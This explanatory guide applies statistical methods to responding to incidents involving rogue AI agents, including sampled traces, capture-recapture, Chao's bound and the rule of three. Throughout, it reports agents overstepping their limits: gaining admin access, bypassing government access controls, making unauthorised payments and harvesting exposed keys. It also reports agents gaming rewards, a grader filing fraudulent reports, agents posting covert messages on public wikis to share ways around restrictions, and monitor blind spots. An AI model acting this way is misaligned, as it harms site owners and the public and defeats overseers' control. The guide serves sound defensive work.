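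The largest gap in the records is in the dates they cover. The agreed period for METR's investigation was 18 days starting on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed came from 7 July or later. Coverage of the first 11 days was therefore close to zero, and sampling messages from 7 July onwards could not reveal this. OpenAI found that the agents gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June, the first of those days, and could run commands on it until 4 July, when their activity overloaded it. OpenAI's list of key events starts even earlier, on 20 April, with the first file an agent is known to have written to the store.

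Responders should therefore give a separate figure for each channel and period, and write "not measured" where they have no sample. Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate what is missing from the list they sampled from, but it needs a second, separately compiled list.

### Testing the search

Coverage will seem too low if a search fails to find an existing record, since the record then appears to be missing, and too high if the searcher credits a message to the wrong agent. METR told its analysis agent to try again with creative methods whenever it failed at first. That probably reduced missed records but may also have added false matches. AI analysts had made other mistakes in the same investigation.

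An investigator can measure both kinds of error by mixing test items into the sample. Some should be effects whose cause is known and present in the records. The share of these whose cause the searcher finds is the second term in the formula for the share traced. Others should come from a period for which no transcripts survive, so any record the searcher claims to find for them must be wrong.

Suppose the searcher traces 72 of 100 real items and 45 of 50 test items known to be in the records, with no false matches. The searcher finds 90% of the items that are in the records, so the records cover about 72 ÷ 0.90, or 80%, of the real items. Without the test, the firm would have put coverage at 72% and scaled up its counts too much.

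### Records that keep only a sample

Monitoring systems that keep only a random sample often sample traces. A trace is the record of one request and all the steps that followed from it. *Sampling*, a guide from the open standard for trace collection OpenTelemetry, describes sampling rates of 1% or lower as common in high-volume systems.

Tools for monitoring agents vary in what they keep. According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, Amazon's agent platform by default indexes 1% of spans, the individual steps in a trace, as searchable summaries. Customers can also have the platform store spans as logs, so a step missing from the index may still be in the logs. LangSmith logs every trace unless the operator sets a lower rate, according to LangChain's *sample traces*. Langfuse, another tracing tool, keeps or drops all the steps in a trace together. A responder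 needs to know which settings applied during the incident, because they may have changed since.

When the rate is known, responders can correct for it with inverse-probability weighting. They count each surviving trace as one divided by its chance of being kept:

estimated total = sum of 1/pᵢ over the surviving traces

where pᵢ is the chance that the system would keep trace i. A trace kept at a 1% rate stands for 100 traces, and one kept at 10% stands for ten. Suppose a system keeps 1% of requests that read customer data and 10% of requests that change it. After an incident, 30 reads and 12 changes survive. The estimate is 30 × 100 + 12 × 10, or 3,120 requests. Applying the 1% rate to everything would have given 4,200. Chance alone could put the true number of reads anywhere from about 2,000 to 4,300.

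The method works only if each trace has a known chance of surviving. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies how to store a sampling threshold with each span, so a responder can calculate the span's weight even if the sampling rate changed during the incident. It leaves the weight undefined for anything kept without random sampling. For example, if an engineer saved ten alarming traces by hand, they are evidence of ten requests, and multiplying them by 100 would be wrong.

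Inverse-probability weighting gives the right answer on average over many incidents, but its estimate for a single incident can be far off. Suppose an agent exported the customer table three times, each time in a separate trace, and the system kept 1% of traces. The chance that it kept none of the three is 0.99³, or about 97%, and the estimate would then be zero. In nearly all the remaining cases one trace survives and counts as 100, so the estimate is 100 exports. The estimates average three over many such incidents, although each one is either zero or at least 100.

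If one export survives, the 95% range for the total is three to about 550, so the estimate of 100 is too uncertain to be much use. The surviving trace only raises the minimum count by one. The agent would have to export the table 69 times, each in a separate trace, before at least one trace was more likely than not to survive. If all 69 exports were in a single trace, they would be as likely to disappear as one export.

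Some systems use tail sampling, which means they wait for a trace to finish and then apply rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error. This preserves failed attempts that a decision made at the start of the trace could miss. But an agent can export a table with a valid password without causing an error or delay. A rule designed to catch malfunctions would treat that export as healthy traffic, so its trace would have the same small chance of being kept as other healthy traffic.

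For severe actions, responders should look for a log that records everything, usually one kept by the target system. OpenTelemetry suggests that companies send the traces they don't sample to low-cost storage, so responders should check for such an archive before assuming the other 99% are lost. As soon as anyone suspects an incident, the company should raise the sampling rate to 100% to capture what the agent does next, though this won't recover anything already lost.

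### Losses along a chain

Following an effect through several records multiplies the losses. Suppose a customer's details appear on a public website. The responder wants to work back from the post to the agent that made it, from that agent to the file it read, from the file to the agent that wrote it, from that agent to its database query, and from the query to the place where the agent found the password. That makes five links. If the responder can establish each one 90% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of completing the chain is

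0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So with 90% coverage at each step, the responder can reconstruct only 59% of such chains. With 93% coverage, the responder can reconstruct 70%. With 25%, which was the coverage of attack messages in METR's first set of transcripts, the responder can reconstruct about one in a thousand.

In practice, failures are often related. One missing transcript can break several links in the same chain, which leaves more of the other chains intact. If each of five links is intact in 90% of chains, the share of complete chains can range from 50%, if every failure breaks a different chain, to 90%, if all the failures fall on the same chains.

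To study how the agents organised themselves, METR traced such chains for 30 randomly chosen agents. Nine of them (30%, with an exact confidence interval of 15 to 49%) had at some point received work that led back, directly or through other agents, to a single coordinator. Any hand-off missing from the transcripts would have hidden a connection, so the true share may well be higher.

Sampling losses compound in the same way when each service chooses traces independently at random. If two services each keep 10% of traces, only 1% survive in both. OpenTelemetry's design avoids this by attaching one random number to each trace, which every service compares with its own threshold. Two services that both keep 10% then keep the same 10%. If one keeps 10% and the other 5%, the first also keeps every trace the second keeps, so 5% survive in both instead of 0.5%. Responders who have to follow requests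 across several services therefore need to know whether those services shared the random number. In the last example, each complete trace has a weight of 20 if they did and 200 if they didn't.

An effect still counts toward the blast radius when the records connecting it to the agent's other actions are missing. If the database's log confirms the query and the public post contains the customer's details, both belong in the minimum estimate, provided other evidence ties them to the agent. But the unrecorded steps may have led to other damage. The file used for one post could have been used for a dozen other posts, and a responder who doesn't know that the file existed has no reason to look for them.

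## How many affected systems have not been found?

Responders can compare separate groups' lists of affected systems to estimate how many nobody has found. The less the lists overlap, the more systems are probably missing. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, after the way biologists count animals by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The reported counts don't support a reliable total for the websites on which OpenAI agents left messages in the spring and summer of 2026, because the searchers shared leads and press reports give the sizes of their lists but not the overlap.

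### How outsiders found the German wiki

After the Hugging Face attack, four researchers searched the public internet for traces of other AI agents. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website software an agent limited to reading could still write to. Its answers included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name of an old wiki program (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). That led them to DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

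*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents working on timed web-research questions. The agents pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Roughly 17,000 of the posts were on DSEWiki, and SiliconANGLE lists PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org among the other sites. The researchers think these agents were a different group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

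A moderator of a German wiki was already deleting AI agents' posts on 2 June, and internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents' edits stopped the next day, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity went undetected until late August, but that is true only of the public.

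### Who found the other sites

Within hours of the report's publication, independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing sites it hadn't mentioned. He had given the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases used by the agents in the report. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Swarmchasers, a volunteer group he belongs to, soon listed at least 14 websites. Meanwhile, Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their own report.

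By 9 September, researchers had identified at least 12 more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). These included a high school teacher's chemistry wiki with close to 30 edits, and text-sharing sites where agents had traded more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys people had left exposed online and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was meant for the public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database. DeGraff also linked some of the activity to a Vanderbilt University web address, which agents had requested tens of thousands of times. Those requests copied the agents' queries and one person's key into a public log. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of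 *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* pointed to Vanderbilt's link-shortening service, with examples from 18 June.

OpenAI said in a statement on 5 September that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but it did not name or count them. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full. Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. OpenAI has therefore confirmed that there were other sites.

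The evidence for DSEWiki was fairly strong even without confirmation. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) notes that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses. Anyone can choose a name or rent a server from Azure, so the sudden stop after OpenAI's apparent visit is better evidence than either.

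Most of the smaller sites have nothing comparable. Volunteers can read the posts but can't see who was running the agents, and Axios notes that nobody has independently confirmed much of what they found. Dates help a little, because a post that a site logged before 4 September can't be an imitation of phrases from the report, but it could still come from another company's agents.

### Estimating a total from two lists

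Suppose there are N affected sites. Group A finds n₁ of them, group B finds n₂, and m sites are on both lists. If the groups searched independently, B should have found about the same share of A's sites as of all sites:

m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This estimate tends to be too high when the lists are short, and it fails completely when they share nothing, because m is then zero. Chapman's version, from 1951, corrects most of the first problem and avoids the second:

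estimated N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Applying this formula to the real lists requires knowing how many sites appear on both. The number is probably at least one, since the chemistry wiki appears in both Axios' account of the Swarmchasers list and Nolan's account of the new finds, but neither article gives a total. The following calculation is therefore hypothetical and uses one list of 18 sites and another of 23.

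| Sites on both lists | Different sites found | Chapman's estimate of the total | Sites still unfound | 95% exact interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 40.5 | About 9 | 33–68 |
| 15 | 26 | 27.5 | 1 or 2 | 26–35 |

Five extra matches bring the estimate down from about 40 sites to about 27, so the groups have to agree on what counts as one site. DSEWiki, for example, is part of prowiki.org. If one group lists the wiki and the other lists prowiki.org, comparing names will miss the match and the estimate will be too high. Vanderbilt's link shortener and its public log raise the same problem. The groups also have to agree on what counts as affected. The FBI site belongs on a list of sites that agents took data from, but not on a list of message boards.

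### Why shared leads make the total look too small

Capture-recapture assumes that being on one list doesn't change a site's chance of being on the other. Wiedermann-Möller's search violated this assumption because it used the first report's data. A search for phrases from known sites is best at finding similar sites, which the first group was also likely to find.

Suppose there are 60 affected sites and group A finds 20. Group B works from A's data and finds 15 of those 20, but only five of the other 40. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 27. Together the groups have found 25 sites, so they would think about two were missing when the real number is 35.

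Groups can follow the same leads without exchanging data. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the agents tested one kind of website software after another, and that the researchers found DSEWiki because their AI model suggested much the same software. If so, groups that each ask an AI model where to look will tend to find the same sites and miss any that the agents reached in ways the models don't suggest.

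The opposite error can occur if a volunteer hears about the first list and looks only for sites that aren't on it. Two lists of 20 with one shared site would give an estimate of about 220, but the overlap would be small because of the volunteer's choice, so we could infer very little from it about the number of sites. A list of only new finds therefore can't serve as the second list. Each group should record every site its method found, including sites it already knew about, and how it found each one.

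OpenAI could probably supply a much better second list. If it kept a log of the addresses its agents contacted, that log would not depend on guesses about names or phrases. Comparing it with the outsiders' lists would show what share of the sites each list had missed.

### The other assumptions

Both groups are more likely to find a busy site than a quiet one. Suppose that 20 of the 60 sites are busy and 40 are quiet, and that each group has a 90% chance of finding any given busy site and a 10% chance of finding any given quiet one. Each group then finds 22 sites on average, and about 17 are on both lists. The estimated total is about 29, less than half the true total, even though the groups never spoke to each other. DSEWiki had thousands of posts, while most of the sites the volunteers found had only a handful, so the real difference in visibility may be even larger.

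Unequal visibility causes this error only when the same sites are hard for both groups to find. A second list from a log that recorded every site equally well would remove it.

Some sites cannot appear on an outsider's list because their only traces are private or deleted, and no calculation from public lists can count them. Outsiders could see the requests to Vanderbilt only because the log was public. DSEWiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters and another site saves those longer than 100, so some of the shorter pages that moderators deleted are permanently lost.

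The number of sites also has to stay fixed while the groups search, and it may have changed here. The agent activity that Majid and colleagues traced continued until September, which could have added sites. Sites can also drop out when their owners delete the posts. If owners delete posts at random between the two searches, the formula still gives roughly the right total for the time of the first search, because the second group loses listed and unlisted sites in the same proportion. But owners are more likely to clean up a site after someone publishes its name. The second group then finds fewer of the listed sites, and the estimate is too high.

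False attributions push the estimate up too. An unrelated site usually makes one list longer without adding a match, because it is unlikely to appear on both lists unless one group copied it from the other. For example, if the lists have 18 and 23 sites with ten shared, five of the 13 sites found only on the longer list might contain ordinary spam. Removing those five would lower the estimate from about 40 to about 32, so the five mistakes would have added almost nine sites to the total.

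In the OpenAI case, shared leads and unequal visibility probably lower the estimate, while false attributions raise it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. The groups should first calculate the estimate without the sites they can't attribute, then repeat the calculation with the doubtful ones included to see how much the result changes.

### Chao's lower bound

With several lists, responders can do better than compare two at a time. The statistician Anne Chao showed that the numbers of items seen exactly once and exactly twice give a lower bound on the number nobody has seen. With t lists, f₁ sites on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, the bound is

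unseen sites ≥ ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂)

For example, suppose five groups find 30 different sites in total. Ten sites are on only one list and five are on exactly two. The lower bound on unseen sites is 4/5 × 100/10 = 8, so the estimated total is at least 38.

The reasoning allows some sites to be harder to find than others. Let p be the chance that any one list includes a particular site. The expected number of sites on no list is the sum of (1 − p)ᵗ over all the sites, and there are similar sums for sites on one list and on two:

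f₀ = Σ(1 − p)ᵗ

f₁ = Σ t × p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹

f₂ = Σ ½t(t − 1) × p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻²

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products can't exceed the product of the two sums of squares. Here, this gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂ × t/(t − 1), which rearranges to Chao's bound. If every site is equally easy to find, the two sides are equal. If some are harder to find than others, the true number of unseen sites is larger than the bound.

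The bound applies to expected counts, so a particular estimate can still exceed the true total by chance. Shared leads usually turn sites found once into sites found twice, which lowers the estimate, so it remains a valid minimum. False attributions are more dangerous because they mostly add to f₁, which the formula squares. If four of the ten sites found once were false attributions, the groups would have found 26 real sites, and the estimated total would fall from 38 to about 29.

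### The chance that the next find is new

A responder deciding whether to keep searching may care less about the total than about what the next find is likely to be. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that it will be a site nobody has seen before:

chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁/n

where n is the total number of finds, counting repeats. If the five lists in the example have 70 entries altogether, the chance is 10/70, or about 14%.

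This works because if we removed one of the 70 entries at random and then found it again, its site would look new only if no other entry listed it. That is true of ten entries.

The 14% is not the share of sites still missing, which is at least 21% (eight of 38) by Chao's bound. A search can return almost nothing but repeats while many sites remain unfound, because it keeps finding the easy sites and rarely finds the hard ones. The 14% estimate also assumes that the next search works like the previous ones, so it can't predict what a new method would find.

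### How the estimates did when the answer was known

Researchers have tried these methods on populations whose size they already knew. In an experiment published in 1967, Edwards and Eberhardt trapped rabbits for 18 nights in an enclosure that held 135. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. In 1973, Carothers published a similar experiment with the 420 taxis in Edinburgh. In one data set, 500 sightings over ten days covered 283 different taxis, including 142 seen once and 81 seen twice.

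| Population | True size | Different ones seen | Estimate if all are equally easy to find | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 135 | 76 | 97 (28% too low) | 131 (3% too low) |
| Taxis | 420 | 283 | 369 (12% too low) | 395 (6% too low) |

Chao's bound did better both times because it doesn't assume that all rabbits or taxis are equally easy to find. Neither population contained anything like a site with no public trace, so errors for websites could be much larger.

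Software inspection is closer to the website search, because several people look for hidden items and write separate lists. In 2000, Briand and colleagues compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in software documents that teams had inspected. With too few inspectors, no method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. The researchers recommended a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. A year later, El Emam and Laitenberger used simulations to study teams of only two inspectors. The best method allowed the inspectors to differ in skill, as Chapman's does, and worked well when its assumptions held. Those assumptions clearly don't hold for websites, so two lists are a poor basis for estimating the total.

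Thisted and Efron tried the Good–Turing approach on a newly discovered poem that a scholar had attributed to Shakespeare. Shakespeare's known works contain 884,647 words, 14,376 of which appear only once, so the chance that the next word is new is about 1.6%. For a poem of 429 words, that predicts about seven new words, and there were nine. The prediction was close, but this is only one test, and scholars dispute whether Shakespeare wrote the poem.

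### When to stop searching

A discovery curve shows the number of different sites found as a search goes on. It rises steeply while most finds are new and flattens as more of them are repeats. The horizontal axis should measure effort, such as leads checked or total finds, because a curve plotted against time also flattens when volunteers lose interest.

Even a stretch with few new systems may be luck. If each find had a 5% chance of being a new system, 60 repeats in a row would happen about 5% of the time. A team could therefore decide in advance to check whether its next 60 finds are all repeats. If they are, the chance that the next find is a new system is probably below 5%. A run of 60 is weaker evidence if the team keeps searching until it gets one, because a long search gives more chances for a lucky run.

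In the OpenAI case, volunteers and researchers identified at least a dozen more sites in the five days after the first report. Part of that rise came from more people joining the search, but the rise gave no reason to stop searching. DeGraff's finds also show why one flat curve isn't enough. The trail of exposed keys led to a government data service and a university's public log, which are quite different from the wikis in the first report. A team that searched only for messages on wikis might have seen its curve flatten without finding either.

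Investigators can reasonably stop searching when the discovery curve has stayed flat under steady effort and a search using different leads also finds only known sites. How long the curve should stay flat depends on the harm a missed site could do. Missing another wiki with a few links would do little harm, but missing a page where an agent posted a working credential could give someone else access. The search for exposed credentials should therefore continue after the search for messages has ended.

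## What does it prove when no evidence of harm is found?

When a search finds no evidence of harm, how much less likely harm becomes depends on the chance that the search would have found it. A clean result is reassuring if that chance is 95%, but responders learn nothing from it if the search could not have found the harm.

After one of its agents entered an Australian agency's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI wrote to the agency in September 2026 that its review had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials" (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI also found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or set up ongoing access, and it offered to provide supporting evidence. In the reported wording, OpenAI is careful about the kinds of harm but doesn't say which records it searched or how likely the search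 was to find each kind.

OpenAI has also made firmer statements. In its August technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that the agents' activity "had no impact" on its customer data. This claim about what happened needs stronger support than a clean search usually gives. OpenAI would have to show either that the agents couldn't have reached customer data or that its search would almost certainly have found any access. In July, before completing its review, OpenAI wrote that there had been "no platform- or account-level compromise" in the cases it described. An unfinished search can't support that statement, but proof that the agents had no route to the systems could.

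### What the statement should include

A useful statement gives the records searched, the dates they cover, the search method, and how often that method finds known cases. Suppose a firm writes, "We found no evidence that the agent read payment details." A customer can do little with that. The firm could instead write:

"We searched the agent's transcripts for 3 to 9 March, which capture about 80% of its activity in that period. An AI reviewer read them all, and staff checked everything it flagged. In a test, the reviewer found 18 of 20 planted cases. We found no case of the agent reading payment details."

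A customer who knows that the agent started on 1 March can now see that the firm searched nothing from the first two days.

The firm should also give a separate detection rate for each kind of harm. In the SecRespond benchmark, AI investigators were better at finding an intruder's files than at finding the changes that let an intruder come back. A firm that relied on them should therefore be less confident when it reports "no ongoing access" than when it reports "no malicious files".

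### From a clean search to a probability

Suppose that, before the search, there is a 20% chance that an incident caused harm, and that the search has a 50% chance of finding harm if it occurred. Out of 1,000 such incidents, 200 caused harm, and the search finds it in 100 of them. The search finds nothing in the other 900, which include 800 harmless incidents and 100 where it missed the harm. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of harm from 20% to 100 in 900, or about 11%.

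In symbols, the probability that harm occurred and the search missed it is p(1 − s). The probability that the search finds nothing is p(1 − s) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − ps. Dividing the first by the second gives

chance of harm after a clean search = p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

| Chance of harm before the search | Search finds 50% | Search finds 80% | Search finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
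| 20% | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |

The formula assumes that the search never reports harm that didn't occur, so staff have to resolve every flag before using it. Until they do, the search can't be counted as having found no harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that monitoring can flag legitimate activity as well as miss problems.

### Estimating the chance of detection

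Detection, like message tracing, depends on both coverage and how well the search works. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the two in its proposal for outside testing of AI developers. Testers would check whether monitors run everywhere the developer uses agents internally, and whether those monitors would detect an agent that went rogue.

For harm that leaves a single record, s is the product of the two rates. The firm states that the records capture 80% of the activity and that the reviewer found 90% of the planted cases, so s is about 72%. If p is 20%, the chance of harm after the clean search is 6.5%. Using only the reviewer's 90% would give 2.4%.

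Twenty planted cases are also too few to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If the reviewer finds 18 of the 20, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer finds more than 95% of cases, a firm would need to plant about 59, and the reviewer would have to find them all.

The cases planted to test the reviewer should resemble the harm the firm is worried about. OpenAI had incidents with a model that worked for long periods and had learned the blind spots of an approval system and worked around them. It then built tests from the failures it had seen, and argued that tests should match the mix and length of real runs. If the planted cases are all short and obvious, the reviewer's score will be too high for agents like that model. It helps if someone outside the search team writes the cases, and the reviewer shouldn't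 know which ones are planted.

The rate also depends on whether the search must find every harmful run or only one. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting any given attacking agent. If 700 agents attack independently, the chance that it detects at least one is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%. If only one agent attacks, the chance is 1%. A monitor that would almost certainly have raised an alarm in the Hugging Face case could therefore be poor at finding a single agent that entered a government website.

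A second search helps most when it misses cases for different reasons than the first. Two independent searches that each find half the cases will together find 75%. If both use the same AI model, they may miss the same cases, and the combined rate could be close to 50%. A firm can measure the combined rate by running both searches on the same planted cases and counting the ones that neither found.

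### When people disagree about the prior

The prior probability p is harder to measure than s. The best source is a set of comparable, fully investigated runs. If a firm examined 40 earlier runs in which an agent came across a database password, and the agent read customer data in six of them, a reasonable starting value for p is 15%, with an interval of about 6 to 30%. Published incidents are a poor substitute because companies and journalists rarely write about runs in which nothing happened.

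Without such a set, p is a judgment based on what the agent could reach, what it was trying to do and how long it had. The firm should write down p before it sees the search results. It also must not use the same fact twice. If it lowers p because no customer has complained, it can't also treat the lack of complaints as a second clean search.

People with different interests will often choose different values of p. Suppose the firm puts p at 5% and a customer puts it at 50%. After a clean search with s at 80%, the firm calculates a 1% chance of harm and the customer 17%. They can still agree on the strength of the search, because a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − s, whatever value of p they chose. Here, it cuts both the firm's odds and the customer's to a fifth of their earlier value.

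The firm and the customer may not need to agree on p to decide what to do. Suppose both accept that replacing every exposed credential is worthwhile if the remaining chance of harm is above 5%. With s at 80%, they only need to agree on whether p was above about 21%. If they can't, the firm can search more thoroughly. If a search with s at 95% also finds nothing, the remaining chance is slightly less than 5% even with the customer's p of 50%.

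### 300 clean records out of a million

When there are too many records to read, a firm may read a random sample. If none of the n records in the sample is harmful, then by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n.

To see why, let r be the share of records that are harmful. The chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

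(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is about −r, so r ≈ 3/n. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided intervals used elsewhere for coverage would give 3.7/n.)

Suppose a firm has a million records and reads 300, all of them clean. The upper limit on the share of harmful records is 3/300, or 1%, so as many as 10,000 harmful records could remain. That assumes the reviewer recognises every harmful record in the sample. If the reviewer misses half, a sampled record is only half as likely to be both harmful and recognised, so the limit doubles to 2%, or 20,000 records. In general, if a reviewer reads n records and recognises a share d of the harmful ones, the limit is 3/(n × d).

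The records must also be drawn independently. If the 300 came from 30 runs, ten from each, and a run's records tend to be all clean or all harmful, the firm has in effect sampled 30 runs, and the limit is closer to 10% of runs.

The sample puts an upper limit on the number of harmful records, but it barely changes the chance that there is at least one. If exactly one of a million records is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. With s = 0.03% and p = 20%, the formula still gives about 20%. The firm would have to read 950,000 records to have a 95% chance of including the harmful one.

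AI developers face the same problem before release. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researchers had trouble predicting the rate of model misbehavior that appears only once in tens of millions of conversations. By the rule of three, showing that a type of misbehavior is rarer than one in ten million takes about 30 million conversations with no misbehavior of that type.

### Checking what the search rejected

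Lawyers use an elusion test to estimate what a document search missed. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often sorts through millions of documents to find them. Lawyers then read a random sample of the documents the software rejected as irrelevant. The elusion rate is the share of that sample that turns out to be relevant.

Suppose an AI reviewer searches a million of an agent's commands and flags 2,000, and staff confirm that 1,200 of those were harmful. The staff then read a sample of 1,500 of the 998,000 rejected commands and find nothing harmful. The 95% upper limit on the elusion rate, which is the share of rejected commands that are harmful, is still about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so the reviewer could have missed about 2,000 harmful commands and found only 38% of the total. To be 95% confident that it found at least 80%, the staff would need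 to read about 10,000 rejected commands and find nothing harmful.

A reviewer who knows that the software rejected a document may be quicker to reject it too. In a 2018 price-fixing case against American chicken producers, the court therefore ordered that a reviewer read 2,000 rejected documents mixed with others, without knowing how any of them had been classified.

The test is less helpful when the original search found nothing. It can still put an upper bound on the number of harmful commands left in the rejected pile, but it can't measure the share of harmful commands that the search finds, because it found none. Only planted cases or known cases from elsewhere can show that the search works.

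Lawyers can also tolerate more misses than responders can. A court expects a reasonable search, and a lawsuit can usually proceed without a few relevant emails. In an agent incident, one missed command that published a working password could matter more than everything the search found.

### OpenAI's search through billions of runs

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched its stored records for other incidents. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing data about its agents' attacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026).

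OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI monitors read the agents' written reasoning, actions and final answers. In one training run for the model that led the attack, the monitors found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files or scoring code and tested the limits of their tools. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common during training. In another case, an agent told to recreate a software package exploited a flaw to copy the original into its answer, and earned a high reward.

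OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to adjust the monitors so that they would catch more of the behaviour seen in the attack. That was sensible for finding similar cases, but it makes the attack a poor test of the monitors, because they had been tuned to detect it. OpenAI called them "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident but gave no percentage. It also said its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. As with the 700 attackers above, a monitor could raise that alert and still miss most of the agents involved.

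The monitors had not run on the tests that led to the attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a METR report from October, found that some of OpenAI's training runs had also gone unmonitored when the review began in July. The absence of alerts from those runs at the time is no evidence of good behaviour, because s was zero. A later search can still examine their transcripts if they survive.

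On 16 September, OpenAI published six new incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 16 October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

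The four newest cases all happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model paid for something on 26 June with a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September, so in July it could have truthfully said that it had found no evidence of such a payment.

In a case OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The task's automated grader marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right, so an investigator who looked only for rejected answers would have missed part of the misconduct. In the 6 October case, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its own findings. Responders should therefore test an AI reviewer even when it had no part in the original incident.

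OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish and when, so dividing them by two billion runs, which gives about one in 100 million, doesn't measure the rate of misconduct. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may turn out to be minor or false alarms.

Outsiders found agents' messages on the German wiki and then on other websites. Engadget notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the wiki incident. OpenAI may already have known about the wiki when most of the edits there stopped in June, so these discoveries don't prove that the review missed anything.

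OpenAI could estimate its review's detection rate for such sites by comparing the outsiders' list with what the review had flagged before the wiki report came out on 4 September. If the review had flagged 14 of 20 sites, for example, the rate would be about 70%, with an interval of 46 to 88%. This would be a better test than replaying the Hugging Face attack, because nobody had adjusted the monitors to find those sites. But it would measure detection only for activity that left public traces.

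At the end of October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current traffic. Detection rates from these tests would apply to the October monitors. To use them for the search that turned up the Medicare case, OpenAI would have to run the August monitors on the same tests or search the old transcripts again with the October monitors.

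## How severe should the incident be rated while facts are missing?

Responders should give the incident a provisional severity rating and state what would change it. They often have to decide within hours whether to stop a system or wake an executive. By then they may have only lower and upper bounds on the harm and a rough idea of how likely serious harm is. That can be enough, because many decisions depend only on whether the harm exceeds some threshold.

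### What to write down

The billing firm knows that its agent read the records of 200 customers and can't rule out that it read all 40,000. Suppose the firm uses four severity levels: level 1 for fewer than 50 customers, level 2 for 50 to 499, level 3 for 500 to 9,999, and level 4 for 10,000 or more. Its first entry might look like this:

| Entry | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Floor rating | Level 2: the agent read 200 customers' records |
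| Ceiling rating | Level 4: up to 40,000 customers, provided the agent used no undiscovered route |
| Working rating | Level 3 |
| Evidence that would change it | The database's own log for the two unlogged hours; any sign that someone has used the data |
| Next review | 6 p.m. today, or as soon as either arrives |

Staff act on the working rating, which should be the highest level whose response is worth starting on the present evidence. The firm can work out that level with the escalation rule below. It shouldn't just take the midpoint of the other two ratings, because severity levels are only ranks, and level 4 isn't twice as bad as level 2.

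The review time matters even if no news comes. If the database log hasn't arrived by 6 p.m., it may not exist, and the firm can no longer use it as a reason to wait.

### Which side of the threshold?

Suppose the firm calls in its full response team for any incident affecting 500 or more customers. If investigators have established that 200 customers were affected but as many as 40,000 could have been, they can't yet tell whether the incident meets that threshold. If they establish 900, it does, even though the true number could still be anywhere from 900 to 40,000. If new evidence instead lowers the maximum to 450, the incident falls below the threshold.

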